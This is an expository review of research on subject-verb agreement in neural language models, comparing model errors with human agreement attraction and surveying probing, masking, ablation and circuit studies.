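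Hobbs and McCoy varied how predictable the subject-verb pairings were. Each verb had 30 possible subjects, ranked from most to least likely, and the probability of the subject at rank r was proportional to 1/r^α. When α is 0, all 30 subjects are equally likely. When α is 1.4, the most likely subject occurs about 40 percent of the time and the second about 15 percent, and when α is 3, the most likely occurs about 83 percent of the time. The nouns in the prepositional phrases did not depend on the ranking, so only the subject helped predict the verb. They trained ten models for each value of α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and others for the extreme case of one subject per verb.

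The test sentences had a subject between two prepositional phrases. They varied in whether the verb had occurred with those nouns in training and whether the other nouns matched the subject in number.

| Nouns and verb seen together in training? | Other nouns match the subject? | Example | Low α | α of about 1.4 | High α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Near the fisher the bridger near the miner listens | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
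| No | Yes | Near the crafter the twirler near the singer lassos | high | high | falls |
| Yes | No | By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades | poor | high | near 100% |
| No | No | By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts | poor | near 100% | poor |

With unpredictable pairings, the models learned which nouns are singular and which are plural, but not which noun the verb agrees with. With very predictable pairings, they found the right noun but mostly learned individual pairs, so they failed on new ones. With moderately predictable pairings, they learned both the number of each noun and which noun the verb agrees with, even though no training sentence showed that this noun was the subject.

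Hobbs and McCoy then checked whether the speech that children hear has a similar distribution. They extracted 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from transcripts of adults speaking English to children up to eight years old, and fitted the same formula to the subjects of the 100 most frequent verbs. The best fit was α = 1.43. Separate fits for each age group ranged from 1.23 to 1.46, with lower values for older children.

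Hobbs and McCoy don't draw strong conclusions from the striking match with 1.4. The best value in the simulation may depend on vocabulary size and sentence design. Real text has a much larger vocabulary and fewer prepositional phrases before verbs. It also includes some sentences that reveal the rule, so a model trained on it may not need this route. The experiment also can't show that children learn this way. Earlier studies found attraction errors in both children and networks trained on speech to children, so the favourable distribution evidently doesn't guarantee success.

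### Are lexical cues only a confound?

Hobbs and McCoy's results make it plausible that lexical cues that confound a test also help a model learn to find the subject during training. A model that learned the rule from word associations could easily keep some of them, so its sensitivity to particular words is weak evidence that it lacks the rule. Wei and colleagues found a mixture of this kind in BERT, which did nearly as well on subject-verb pairs it had never seen as on familiar ones but strongly favoured frequent verb forms.

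The conclusion also depends on what one expects a grammar to be. Chomsky's example assumes that the agreement rule is independent of word meaning. *Does BERT really agree?* refers to construction grammar, a school of linguistics that describes knowledge of language as a stock of patterns, some tied to particular words and others fully general. On that view, a speaker or model can know agreement well and still apply it more reliably to familiar words. The human results on nonce sentences are consistent with this.

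Some dependence on words is still a weakness, however. A model that fails on "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts" hasn't learned a rule that covers every subject and verb, even if it is right about nearly all the sentences that people write. In Hobbs and McCoy's table, models with unpredictable pairings did well on unfamiliar words as long as there was no attractor, and models with predictable pairings handled attractors as long as the words were familiar. Only sentences with both an attractor and an unfamiliar pairing exposed both kinds of failure. In the 2022 study, BERT passed tests of each difficulty separately, but its accuracy collapsed when they were combined.

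## Comparing a model's errors with people's

BERT failed on meaningless sentences with attractors. Lasri and colleagues could judge how serious this failure was only because they had also tested people, who did worse on those sentences too. People also make agreement errors in ordinary sentences. A speaker who knows English grammar may say "The key to the cabinets are on the table" but would call the sentence wrong on reflection.

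### Agreement attraction in people

Psychologists call this error agreement attraction. In Bock and Miller's 1991 experiments, participants heard the start of a sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets", repeated it and finished the sentence as they liked. They made many more agreement errors when the start contained an attractor. Wagers, Lau and Phillips report averages over many such studies in *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (2009). People used a plural verb after 13 percent of beginnings like "The key to the cabinets", but a singular verb after only 3 percent of beginnings like "The keys to the cabinet".

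Distance can't explain this asymmetry, because the second noun is equally close to the verb in both sentences. A common explanation is that the mind marks plural nouns but leaves singular ones unmarked, so a singular attractor has no mark to pass on. Solinsky and Pakhomov found something similar inside language models.

The attractor's position in the syntax tree also affects how often it causes errors. Wagers and colleagues cite an experiment with phrases like "The inscription on the door of the toilets", in which the middle noun caused more errors than the last one, although the last noun is next to the verb. In other experiments, a plural noun in a relative clause ("The editor who rejected the books") caused fewer errors than one in a prepositional phrase. Attraction also occurs in questions such as "Are the helicopter for the flights safe?", where the verb comes before both nouns.

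Wagers and colleagues studied reading instead of speaking. Their participants pressed a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses showed where they had difficulty. A wrong verb normally slows readers down, but it slowed them less when an attractor matched it. This happened even in "The drivers who the runner wave to each morning", where "drivers" isn't between "runner" and "wave".

An attractor didn't make a correct verb harder to read, however. If readers had stored "the key to the cabinets" as plural by mistake, they would have stumbled over the correct "is" about as often as they overlooked the wrong "are". Wagers and colleagues conclude that readers usually store the subject's number correctly, and that the error arises at the verb, when readers search their memory for a matching noun and sometimes find the wrong one.

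### What a model's errors can show

A model that prefers "are" after "The key to the cabinets" may lack the agreement rule and match the verb to nearby nouns, or it may have the rule and sometimes apply it to the wrong noun, as people seem to do.

Attraction errors alone don't show whether a model handles agreement as people do or just matches the verb to the last noun. Either a person or a model that follows the last noun can produce "The key to the cabinets are". The small Pythia models in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* made many attraction errors early in training, when they mostly matched the verb to the noun before it.

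The second reading also needs adjusting for transformers. People find it hard to hold several unfinished clauses in mind, but a transformer can use every earlier word in its context directly. Lappin attributes large models' good results on nested sentences to this access. Transformers can still confuse similar nouns, as people do. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, cite work suggesting that attention weights are subject to the same kind of interference as human memory searches.

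More specific patterns can separate the readings:

- A model that follows the last noun should make most errors when the attractor is next to the verb. If the model uses the tree, the attractor's position in the tree should matter more.
- Guessing after losing track of the subject gives 50 percent accuracy. A score far below that means that something is consistently steering the model to the wrong noun or the wrong verb form.
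- If errors depend on something irrelevant to the grammar, such as the length of a clause, the model is probably using a heuristic.

A program that parsed every sentence perfectly would make no attraction errors, and so would not resemble people. Human-like errors are evidence about whether a model processes sentences as people do, which is separate from whether it has learned the agreement rule.

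### Which sentences produce the errors

Linzen and Leonard (2018) gave people and LSTMs the same sentence beginnings in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. The 384 participants, recruited online, each read 32 test items and 56 others, and chose "is" or "are" for each. One group saw the words flash by, another revealed them one at a time, and a third had unlimited time. The LSTMs were trained on 1.27 million sentence beginnings from Wikipedia to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural.

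Both people and networks made more errors with an attractor, especially a plural one after a singular subject. Their overall error rates were also similar. People erred 22.6 percent of the time with a singular subject and a plural attractor in a relative clause, and the larger networks erred 24 percent of the time in their worst condition. Without an attractor, people still erred about 7 percent of the time, probably from lapses of attention, while the networks made no errors.

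People made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was in a relative clause ("The demo tape that promoted the rock singers") than in a prepositional phrase ("The demo tape from the popular rock singers"), while the networks made many more errors with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases. The human difference on its own was statistically significant in only one of the three groups.

A second experiment, with 144 new participants, used sentence beginnings like "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". Only the first of the two possible attractors affected people's errors, so they made no more errors with "the worms near the trees" than with "the worms near the tree". The networks made more errors when both nouns were plural, in line with the 2016 finding that LSTM errors rise with each attractor. When Linzen and Leonard moved the relative clause next to the verb ("the bird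 near the trees that eats the worms"), the networks' error rate more than doubled.

Researchers suspected that the networks had learned to expect relative clauses to be short, and tested this with the sentence openings "The lion that the tigers", "The lion that the hungry tigers" and "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers". The next verb should agree with "tigers", the last word of each. But as the clause grew longer, the networks increasingly chose a singular verb to agree with "lion", as if the clause had already ended. This is good evidence of a faulty heuristic, because limited memory can't explain an error when the right noun is directly before the verb.

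These networks had learned only to predict a verb's number, which is not how people learn a language. Arehalli and Linzen therefore used language models to simulate six published human experiments, mostly with the original sentences. They trained LSTMs on 80 million words of Wikipedia and about a million words of news, and also tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

To compare a model with people who complete sentences, they turned its probabilities into an error rate:

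simulated error rate = P(wrong form) / (P(right form) + P(wrong form))

The simulated error rate is one minus the model-weighted score for a single verb, so a model can pass a trial and still have a simulated error rate of nearly 50 percent. For the reading experiments, the measure was surprisal, −log₂ P(word | previous words), which rises roughly in line with reading time.

| What people do | Example | LSTMs | GPT-2 |
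|---|---|---|---|
| Make more errors with plural attractors than singular ones | The demo tape from the rock singers | Yes | Yes |
| Make more errors with attractors in prepositional phrases than in relative clauses | The tape from the singers, the tape that promoted the singers | No difference | No difference |
| Follow the noun higher in the tree more than the one nearer the verb | The threat to the presidents of the company | Opposite | Yes |
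| Tend to agree with the nearer noun after "or" | The boy or the girls | Yes, but weaker | Yes, but weaker |
| Use more plural verbs when a group acts as individuals | The gang on the motorcycles | No | No |
| Overlook more errors when the attractor follows a preposition than when it is a direct object | The waitress who sat near the girls, who sat the girls | No | Yes |
| Overlook wrong verbs but don't stumble over right ones | The musicians who the reviewer praise | Partly | No clear attraction |

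GPT-2 matched people better than the LSTMs did on structure, but it reproduced only some of the pattern. It was also sometimes more accurate than people. On the sentences about the demo tape, its error rates ranged from 1.2 to 7.7 percent, while people's reached almost 15 percent and the LSTMs were often wrong more than half the time when there was an attractor.

Arehalli and Linzen also trained some LSTMs to label each word with the way it combines with its neighbours. This extra training made the errors more human-like in some experiments and less so in others. LSTMs trained only on the news text made more errors with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases, while those trained only on Wikipedia made about the same number with both. A model's errors therefore depend partly on its training text, so one network can't represent every model of its type.

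#### Larger transformers

Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023), in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, tested 32 versions, with 16 million to 364 million parameters, of T5, a transformer that converts one text into another. They trained the models further to change sentences from the past tense to the present, so that "The professor liked the dean" became "The professor likes the dean". "Liked" doesn't show number, so the model has to work out whether the new verb should be singular or plural. None of the extra training sentences had a noun between the subject and the verb, so they fit agreement with either the subject or the nearest noun.

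Larger models made fewer errors, and most models had the same asymmetry between singular and plural subjects as people. People also make more errors with prepositional phrases than with relative clauses, but only two of the 32 models did so significantly, and four made significantly more with relative clauses. With two nouns after the subject, every model made more errors when the attractor was next to the verb than when it was higher in the tree. Models also made more errors with two attractors than with a single one higher in the tree, which isn't true of people.

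The test sentences weren't ideal for this comparison. In a phrase like "the friend near the dean by the advisors", "by the advisors" can describe the friend instead of the dean, which would put "advisors" as high in the tree as "dean". Wilson and colleagues report essentially the same result from a preliminary test with the sentences from the original human experiment. But GPT-2 behaved in the opposite way in Arehalli and Linzen's simulation of that experiment. The models are similar in size, so the difference probably comes from their training or from the tense-changing task.

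In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), von der Malsburg and Padó compared the predictions of eleven transformers of up to 4 billion parameters with the reading times that Wagers and colleagues had collected. They chose medium-sized models because earlier research had found that these predict reading times better than smaller or larger ones. The sentences covered all eight combinations of a singular or plural subject, a singular or plural second noun, and a verb that did or didn't agree with the subject.

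With prepositional phrases, as in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were", the models' errors matched people's well. A plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb "were" by an average of 2.4 bits, which makes it about five times as probable. All eleven models showed this effect. Nine also showed a smaller effect after plural subjects. Reading experiments haven't found that effect in people, but two experiments on speaking have.

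An ordinary agreement test would have missed this attraction. Without an attractor, the wrong verb after a singular subject had about 7.2 bits more surprisal than the right one, and the attractor reduced this gap by about 2.3 bits. With the attractor, the right verb was still roughly 30 times as probable as the wrong one, so a typical trial would count as correct. A model can therefore show human-like interference and still have near-perfect accuracy.

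The match did not hold for relative clauses. The models' predictions varied widely, and none reproduced the human asymmetries. GPT-2 had also failed on these sentences in Arehalli and Linzen's study. Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers don't explain how people process agreement, and that success on one construction is a poor guide to success on others. Their study measured how closely the models resemble readers, so its results don't show that the models lack the agreement rule.

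### The dispute over nested clauses

Nested clauses are harder for both people and models, and they have led to the sharpest disagreement about whether a model's errors show that it lacks a rule. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested an LSTM trained on Italian with sentences like "Il ragazzo che la figlia vicino alla donna ama conosce il contadino", literally "the boy whom the daughter near the woman loves knows the farmer". The outer verb, "conosce", agrees with "ragazzo". The inner verb, "ama", agrees with "figlia", and the phrase "vicino alla donna" comes between them.

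The researchers had predicted from the LSTM's internal workings that it could track only one such long-distance link at a time. It did well on the outer verb, but when the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb because it mostly made that verb agree with the outer subject.

They then tested 61 Italian speakers. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. But they stayed above chance on the inner verb, if only just (p = 0.028). Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the network and people may differ in degree. The network can follow one long-distance link and fails on two, while people may follow two and fail on three.

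The human margin is less certain than it looks, because people and the network did different tasks. Participants read whole sentences word by word and reported violations, and the researchers counted the wrong verbs that participants missed. Up to two thirds of the sentences contained some violation. Someone who guessed "incorrect" two times out of three would catch about 67 percent of the wrong verbs without following the grammar, so 50 percent is not a reliable chance baseline here.

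Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, repeated the test in English with four sizes of GPT-2. The largest was nearly perfect on the short version, "The keys that the man holds are red". With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance.

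Accuracy fell below chance in only one of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns, "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". The first noun, the last noun and most of the nouns are plural there, so matching the verb to any of these gives the wrong form. But these rules also fail on the reverse case, "The key that the men near the cabinet hold", where GPT-2 stayed above chance, so a general preference for plural verb forms, which all the models had, must have contributed. The study had no human participants of its own, and the comparison in its title relies on the Italian speakers, who had done a different task in a different language from the models.

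#### Lampinen's reply

According to Millière, Lampinen objected in 2023 that the comparison was unfair. The Italian speakers had received instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer, while the models had received only the test sentence. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a large model from DeepMind, several example sentences before each trial, and it did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people performed near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, even after practice.

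Lappin adds that the large model beat people on almost all the nested structures when its prompt included only two examples, which contain less information than the participants' instructions. Eight examples improved the results further. Model size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since GPT-3, which is much larger than GPT-2, also failed to beat chance on the hard condition without examples.

This answers the claim that transformers can't handle such sentences, but it doesn't settle what they know without examples. The examples may show a model what kind of text to expect, which lets it use a rule it already has. If they share the structure of the test sentence, the model could also pick up a narrow pattern from them, such as "agree with the noun after 'that'". Giving examples with a different structure would help separate these explanations. The same doubt applies to people, who could have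 learned a strategy from hundreds of sentences with feedback.

Recent work on nested clauses mostly tests comprehension with questions about who did what. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) cites Hardt's finding that models given examples are almost perfect on nested sentences. In its own test, people averaged at most 41.7 percent accuracy on each of seven difficult structures. The paper suggests that most of these structures strain working memory, which is larger in models than in people.

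*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on 9,720 questions about 360 nested sentences. The models did worse as the nesting deepened, and their advantage on plausible sentences over implausible ones with the same structure grew. For people, plausibility helped at some depths and hurt at others. The models' growing advantage on plausible sentences suggests that they rely on word meanings when the structure becomes difficult. But answering questions about a sentence requires more than choosing a verb form, so the same may not be true in agreement tests.

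### When to test people, and how

Researchers can measure how often a model chooses the right verb in clear sentences without testing people, because the grammar determines which verb is right. They need human results to claim that a model does or doesn't resemble people, or that its errors show a missing rule. Human results also reveal faulty or ambiguous items. The people in Marvin and Linzen's study often made errors on sentences with relative clauses, so a model that makes as many errors on those sentences does no worse than they did.

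People and models should see the same items. Wilson and colleagues compared their models mainly with published findings on other sentences, so the sentences given to people and models could differ more in wording. Items dropped for one group must also be dropped for the other. Linzen and Leonard excluded five of their 32 items from the simulation because the networks made unusually many errors on them, mostly because of rare words. Comparing the networks' results on the remaining 27 with people's results on all 32 would confound a difference in items with a difference between people and networks.

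The model and the people should also do the same task. Both can choose between "is" and "are" after a prefix, which gives a left-to-right model the same words as the participant. If people instead look for errors in complete sentences, their results also depend on how attentive they are and how willing they are to report an error. Even on the same task, a model makes one fixed choice per item, while a group of people produces a percentage. The simulated error rate makes the two easier to compare.

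Instructions and practice are the hardest conditions to match between people and models, because people need some explanation of the task and a language model can run without any. The nested-clause dispute is a reason to report people's first few trials separately from their later ones. The first trials are a fairer comparison for a model given no examples, and the later ones for a model given some.

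## Testing how a model arrives at the form

Researchers can read and change every number a language model computes on the way to its answer, whereas they can't observe what a person computes before saying "are". They can therefore test which words and which parts of the model its choice of verb form depends on.

Accuracy can't show how a model arrives at the form, because a surface rule and a grammatical analysis can produce the same choices. But they often depend on different words. For instance, a model that follows the last-noun rule doesn't use "que", so hiding that word should leave its choices unchanged.

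### Reading number from the representations

Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers for every word, called the word's representation, using that list and the lists of earlier words. Wei and colleagues used probing classifiers to predict grammatical number from these representations. If a classifier does well on new examples, the representations contain grammatical number in a form that the classifier can extract.

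Li and colleagues probed their French transformer in this way for both kinds of agreement. They labelled each word's last-layer representation with the grammatical number of the sentence's target. They then trained a separate classifier for each word class in each part of the sentence, using 80 percent of the examples, and tested it on the rest. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Words probed | Participle agreement | Subject-verb agreement |
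|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | 58.6 | 59.5 |
| Between cue and target | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| After the target | 73.6 | 78.1 |

The low accuracy before the cue is expected, because a left-to-right model processes those words before it reaches the cue. They can indicate the cue's number only through an article or adjective that agrees with it. In phrases like "bureaux en métal qu'il a trouvés" (metal desks that he found), the classifiers were nearly perfect at every position between cue and target. They predicted a plural participle even from the representations of the singular words "métal", "il" and "a". Accuracy fell quickly after the target, especially in sentences with an attractor.

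So the model carries the number forward until the target and then largely drops it. But the classifier is trained on the right answers, so its success doesn't show that the model itself selects the right noun. The representation of "a" might contain the number of every recent noun, and the classifier could have learned which one to pick out. The results for the two kinds of agreement are also nearly the same, so they don't show whether the model treats them differently.

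### Information that a model doesn't use

A model can also fail to use information that a classifier finds. *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2022), an earlier study of participles only, scored the classifiers separately on trials that the transformer got right and wrong. From the words between cue and target, the classifiers read the correct number 94.6 percent of the time when the transformer had chosen the right participle, and 83.9 percent when it had chosen the wrong one. So in many failed trials, the correct number was available but didn't determine the transformer's choice.

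The same study found many copies of the information in each representation. A classifier restricted to 90 of the representation's values was 90.1 percent accurate, compared with 94.8 percent for one that used them all. When the researchers removed those 90 values and trained a new classifier on the rest, it still scored 93.8 percent. So finding one place where grammatical number can be decoded doesn't show where the model reads it.

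Brackets give a clearer case, because the correct procedure is known exactly. In a string such as "([{}])", each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one that is still open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on such strings. Classifiers could partly predict the depth (the number of open brackets) at each point, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. But deleting the part of the representation that the depth classifier used had little effect on the model's accuracy.

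Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen attention link.

The model may nevertheless use the information the classifiers found. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the same kind of information from the calculation that sets the attention weights, attention to the right bracket collapsed. Whether information appears to matter can depend on where in the network researchers remove it.

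### Hiding words while the model predicts the target

Li and colleagues tested which earlier words their transformer's choice depends on by masking some of them. Left-to-right models already have a mask that sets the attention weights of all later words to zero. The researchers extended it to chosen earlier words, but only when the model predicts the target, leaving all earlier processing unchanged.

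In "Les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés", hiding "que" lowered the log-probability of the plural participle from −5.9 to −13.7 and that of the singular from −8.3 to −11.9, making the incorrect singular more likely than the plural.

The table gives accuracy in percent for all sentences and for the hardest group, in which none of the five surface rules gives the right form. "Cue" includes the noun's article and adjectives, since these also show its number.

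| Hidden words | Participles, all | Participles, hardest | Subject-verb, all | Subject-verb, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 73.8 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| "Que" | 78.8 | 30.8 | 96.7 | 89.3 |
| Cue | 71.4 | 33.1 | 89.1 | 67.9 |
| Cue and "que" | 66.9 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 63.8 |
| All other words between cue and target | 87.1 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 51.0 |

(Li and colleagues give 76.1 percent elsewhere for the unmodified model on the hardest participles. They don't explain the difference.)

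Hiding "que" lowers performance by 15.8 points on participle agreement but by only 2.2 on subject-verb agreement. This difference is expected, because in French only the participle gets its number through "que". The classifiers could identify number equally well in both kinds of sentence, but the model relies on different words in each.

Distance could explain part of the contrast. The participle sentences have only about half as many words between cue and target, so "que" is a larger share of what the model can draw on. But hiding all the other intervening words in these sentences, usually several, lowers the score by only 7.5 points, so "que" clearly has a special role there.

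#### Does using "que" amount to syntax?

Hiding "que" would lower a transformer's accuracy on participles whether it analysed the clause or followed the simple rule "agree with the noun before 'que'", because the rule also needs "que" to find the noun. The hardest group of sentences is more informative, because the rule gives the wrong form in all of them. The transformer is right on 73.8 percent of these sentences when "que" is visible and 30.8 percent when it is hidden, so it uses "que" even where the simple rule fails.

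A default to the singular can explain accuracy as low as 10 percent, even if nothing is steering the model to the wrong noun. Nearly all the targets in the hardest participle group are plural, so a model that defaults to the singular without evidence of number will get nearly all of them wrong. Over the whole participle set, accuracy with both the cue and "que" hidden is 66.9 percent, little better than the 65.1 percent baseline of always choosing the singular. Li and colleagues confirm that plural targets are mainly responsible for the below-chance scores when "que" is hidden.

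Hiding a word also blocks only its direct effect on the prediction. The representations of later words were computed with that word visible, and the classifiers found that they contain its number. In the participle-only study, the researchers hid the noun but not its article and adjectives, and accuracy was 84.0 percent instead of 71.4. The models and test sets differ slightly, but the gap suggests that the model can get the number from "les" when "offres" is hidden. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a word is unimportant. The 2.2-point drop for "que" in subject-verb sentences may understate its role, because "que" could have marked the start of the relative clause for the words after it.

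#### Why the relative clause matters more than the subject

For subject-verb agreement, hiding the words of the relative clause lowered accuracy to 82.0 percent, while hiding the subject lowered it only to 89.1 percent. In the hardest group, hiding the clause lowered accuracy to 51.0 percent, about chance. This seems odd at first, because the verb agrees with the subject and nothing in the relative clause should affect it.

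Li and colleagues suggest that all the words in the clause carry the subject's number, and that the model also needs to know where the clause ends to use that number properly. They cite Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), who found that models use information about the boundaries of relative clauses when they predict a verb's number. They add that their explanation needs further experiments.

There is also a simpler reason to expect the result. Hiding the clause removes about ten words, while hiding the subject removes two or three and leaves many others that still encode the subject's number. If the model can read the number from any of several words, hiding the clause should hurt its performance more, because it removes more of those words.

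The intervention may also disrupt the prediction in ways unrelated to number. With the clause hidden, the model predicts the word after "Les hommes que j'ai vus" (the men that I saw) from "Les hommes que" alone. The relative clause then seems to have only just begun, so a main verb should not come next. The test may therefore compare two verb forms that both have low probability in that position.

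The example with "les cadeaux" shows such damage. Hiding "que" made the plural participle about 2,400 times less probable, but it also made the singular about 37 times less probable. The model had lost information about number, and it also expected any form of "accepter" less. Accuracy does not measure this drop in expectation because it only compares the two forms.

A control helps to separate the two effects. Li and colleagues' last row is a control for participles, because hiding many other words did less harm than hiding "que" alone. Sharma and colleagues' random links are a control for brackets. For the subject-verb result, a useful control would be to hide equal numbers of words inside the clause and elsewhere, and to report singular and plural targets separately.

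### Switching off parts of a network

Interventions can also target parts of a network instead of the words. Yair Lakretz and others did this for an LSTM in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They used the English network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained, which has two layers of 650 units. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested the network on template sentences each time.

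Only two units had a large and consistent effect on the difficult sentences, unit 776 when the subject was plural and unit 988 when it was singular. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a loss of less than 10 points.

| Example | All units on | Unit 776 off | Unit 988 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
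| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |

The researchers then followed the two units word by word. An LSTM unit has an input gate that controls what enters its memory, a forget gate that controls what stays there, and an output gate that controls what it passes on. At the subject, the input gate opens and the unit stores the number. The input gate then mostly closes, so later nouns can't overwrite the value, and the forget gate keeps it in place. Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's connections raise the probability of verbs with the matching number.

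The rest of the network tracked the number of the most recent noun. A classifier trained on all the other units could read the subject's number for a few words. By the time an attractor arrived, its score had dropped to zero on a scale where 0.5 is chance, which means it was reading the attractor's number. The same LSTM therefore contained both a last-noun mechanism and a separate store for the subject's number. Accuracy shows only which mechanism determined the model's choice more often.

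Storing number is not enough to show syntactic knowledge, because the network also has to store and release it at the right points in the sentence. The researchers found other units whose activity followed the structure of the sentence. According to Lakretz and colleagues' later study, one of these units tracked the link between main subject and verb across several constructions. It had strong connections to the two number units. The 2019 study concluded that LSTMs use genuinely syntactic mechanisms "to some extent".

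The researchers also based their prediction about nested clauses on these mechanisms, and the Italian experiment confirmed it. A correct prediction about new sentences supports a proposed mechanism better than another high score on the old ones.

Finlayson and colleagues (2021), cited by Li and colleagues, made controlled changes to transformers' input sentences and traced the effects. They found that the models use similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar syntactic structure.

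### Circuits for agreement

Researchers have more recently looked for circuits, which are small sets of components (usually neurons and attention heads) that together produce a behaviour. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compute their own weights over the earlier words in parallel.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced agreement in an English model, Pythia-1b, and in ten training runs of a smaller one. Their main test sentences have a prepositional phrase, as in "The guard near the doctors". They start from the average margin between the right and wrong verb forms, which is 3.48 for Pythia-1b, and test a proposed circuit in two ways:

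- Replace the activity of its components with their average over many sentences. If the circuit is necessary, the margin should shrink towards zero.
- Replace the activity with that from the matching sentence whose subject has the other number. If the circuit is sufficient, the margin should reverse and approach −3.48.

Their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject and hardly at all to singular nouns, which fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's finding that models mark the plural. The head carries this signal to the last word of the prefix. Eight neurons there raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms, and five of these work against the correct form.

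Replacing the circuit's activity with its average reduced the margin from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of 78 percent. Swapping in activity from the other sentence moved the margin to −2.29, 83 percent of the way to a full reversal. The circuit was about as effective in sentences with relative clauses instead of the prepositional phrase, and in 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

The swap worked much less well when an adverb stood before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". It covered only 42 percent of the distance, and the model still preferred the original verb form. The adverb doesn't affect agreement, so the model must carry the subject's number some other way in these sentences. Yao and colleagues note that other components carry part of the signal, and they don't claim their circuit is the complete mechanism.

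#### Stable accuracy, changing mechanism

The models learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training. Pythia-1b got both versions of a sentence pair right 99.0 percent of the time at step 2,000 and 94.8 percent at the end of training, at step 143,000. Meanwhile, the mechanism changed. Two attention heads in the last layer contributed most early on, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important. The number of neurons needed at the subject to control at least half of the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000.

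Measuring only accuracy would have revealed almost none of this change. The findings also limit how far a circuit generalises, because it may describe only one stage of one training run. The leading heads at the end of training differed across the smaller model's ten runs. Sharma and colleagues found similar variation on a small scale. They trained four copies of a two-layer network on sentences with up to three attractors, and all four scored above 99 percent. Blocking the second layer's attention to the subject reduced three of them to guessing. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

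#### The same heads in different languages

According to Yao and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found an attention head in Gemma 2B that carries grammatical number for both English and Spanish. Gidi and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models, using prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which the model has to continue with "speaks".

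They ran each model on a prompt with one pronoun and on a matching prompt with another, such as "I" and "he". They then repeated the "I" run, replaced the output of a single head with its output from the "he" run, and measured how far this restored the preference for "speaks" over "speak":

recovery = (margin after replacement − margin with "I") / (margin with "he" − margin with "I")

A value of 1 means that the head alone restored the whole preference, and 0 means that it had no effect. The researchers repeated this for every head to map which heads matter for a language, then compared the maps of different languages within the same model.

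Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the maps correlated at 0.59 on average, though individual pairs varied widely. Maps for languages without agreement, such as Swedish and Chinese, were much less similar on a related measure that also works for those languages. English was in between. In all six models, its map resembled those of the inflecting languages more closely when the prompt called for the "-s" form. The important heads also divided their attention among the pronoun, the verb and other words in similar ways across languages.

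The models evidently reuse some of the same components whenever a verb has to change form. However, the test involves almost no syntax. The pronoun is always the last word before the verb, so a model could solve every item by learning which ending follows which pronoun. The prompts also look more like the heading of a verb table than a sentence. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to ordinary text.

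### Confounds inside the experiments

Experiments on a model's internal parts still use test sentences and so share their weaknesses. Gidi and colleagues, following earlier circuit studies, use only items that the model gets right. In a model like the LSTM, where a last-noun mechanism competes with a better one, this removes the cases in which the last-noun mechanism overrode the better one. At the end of training, Pythia-1b made errors only on sentences with an attractor, so such a filter would discard the most informative trials about attraction.

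*Beyond Patching* reuses sentences from Marvin and Linzen and from BLiMP to study GPT-2. One of its three agreement tasks has no noun between subject and verb, as in "The author", so matching the verb to the nearest noun solves it. The components that matter for this task closely resemble those for the larger Marvin and Linzen set, which includes sentences with attractors. The overlap could mean that the model finds every subject in the same way, or that the method detects a step all these tasks share, which is choosing a verb form once the number is known.

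The two components the study classes as most specific to agreement also had a clear effect on tasks where the model chooses between "he" and "she", so they may serve a broader purpose than agreement.

*Beyond Patching* cites work showing that the circuit researchers find can also depend on which comparison sentences they pair with the test sentences. The paper's own method avoids such pairs by looking for what several paraphrases of each sentence have in common. In its BLiMP pairs, the word before the subject changes along with the subject, so a component that responds to the contrast could be getting the number from "these" without identifying "students" as the subject.

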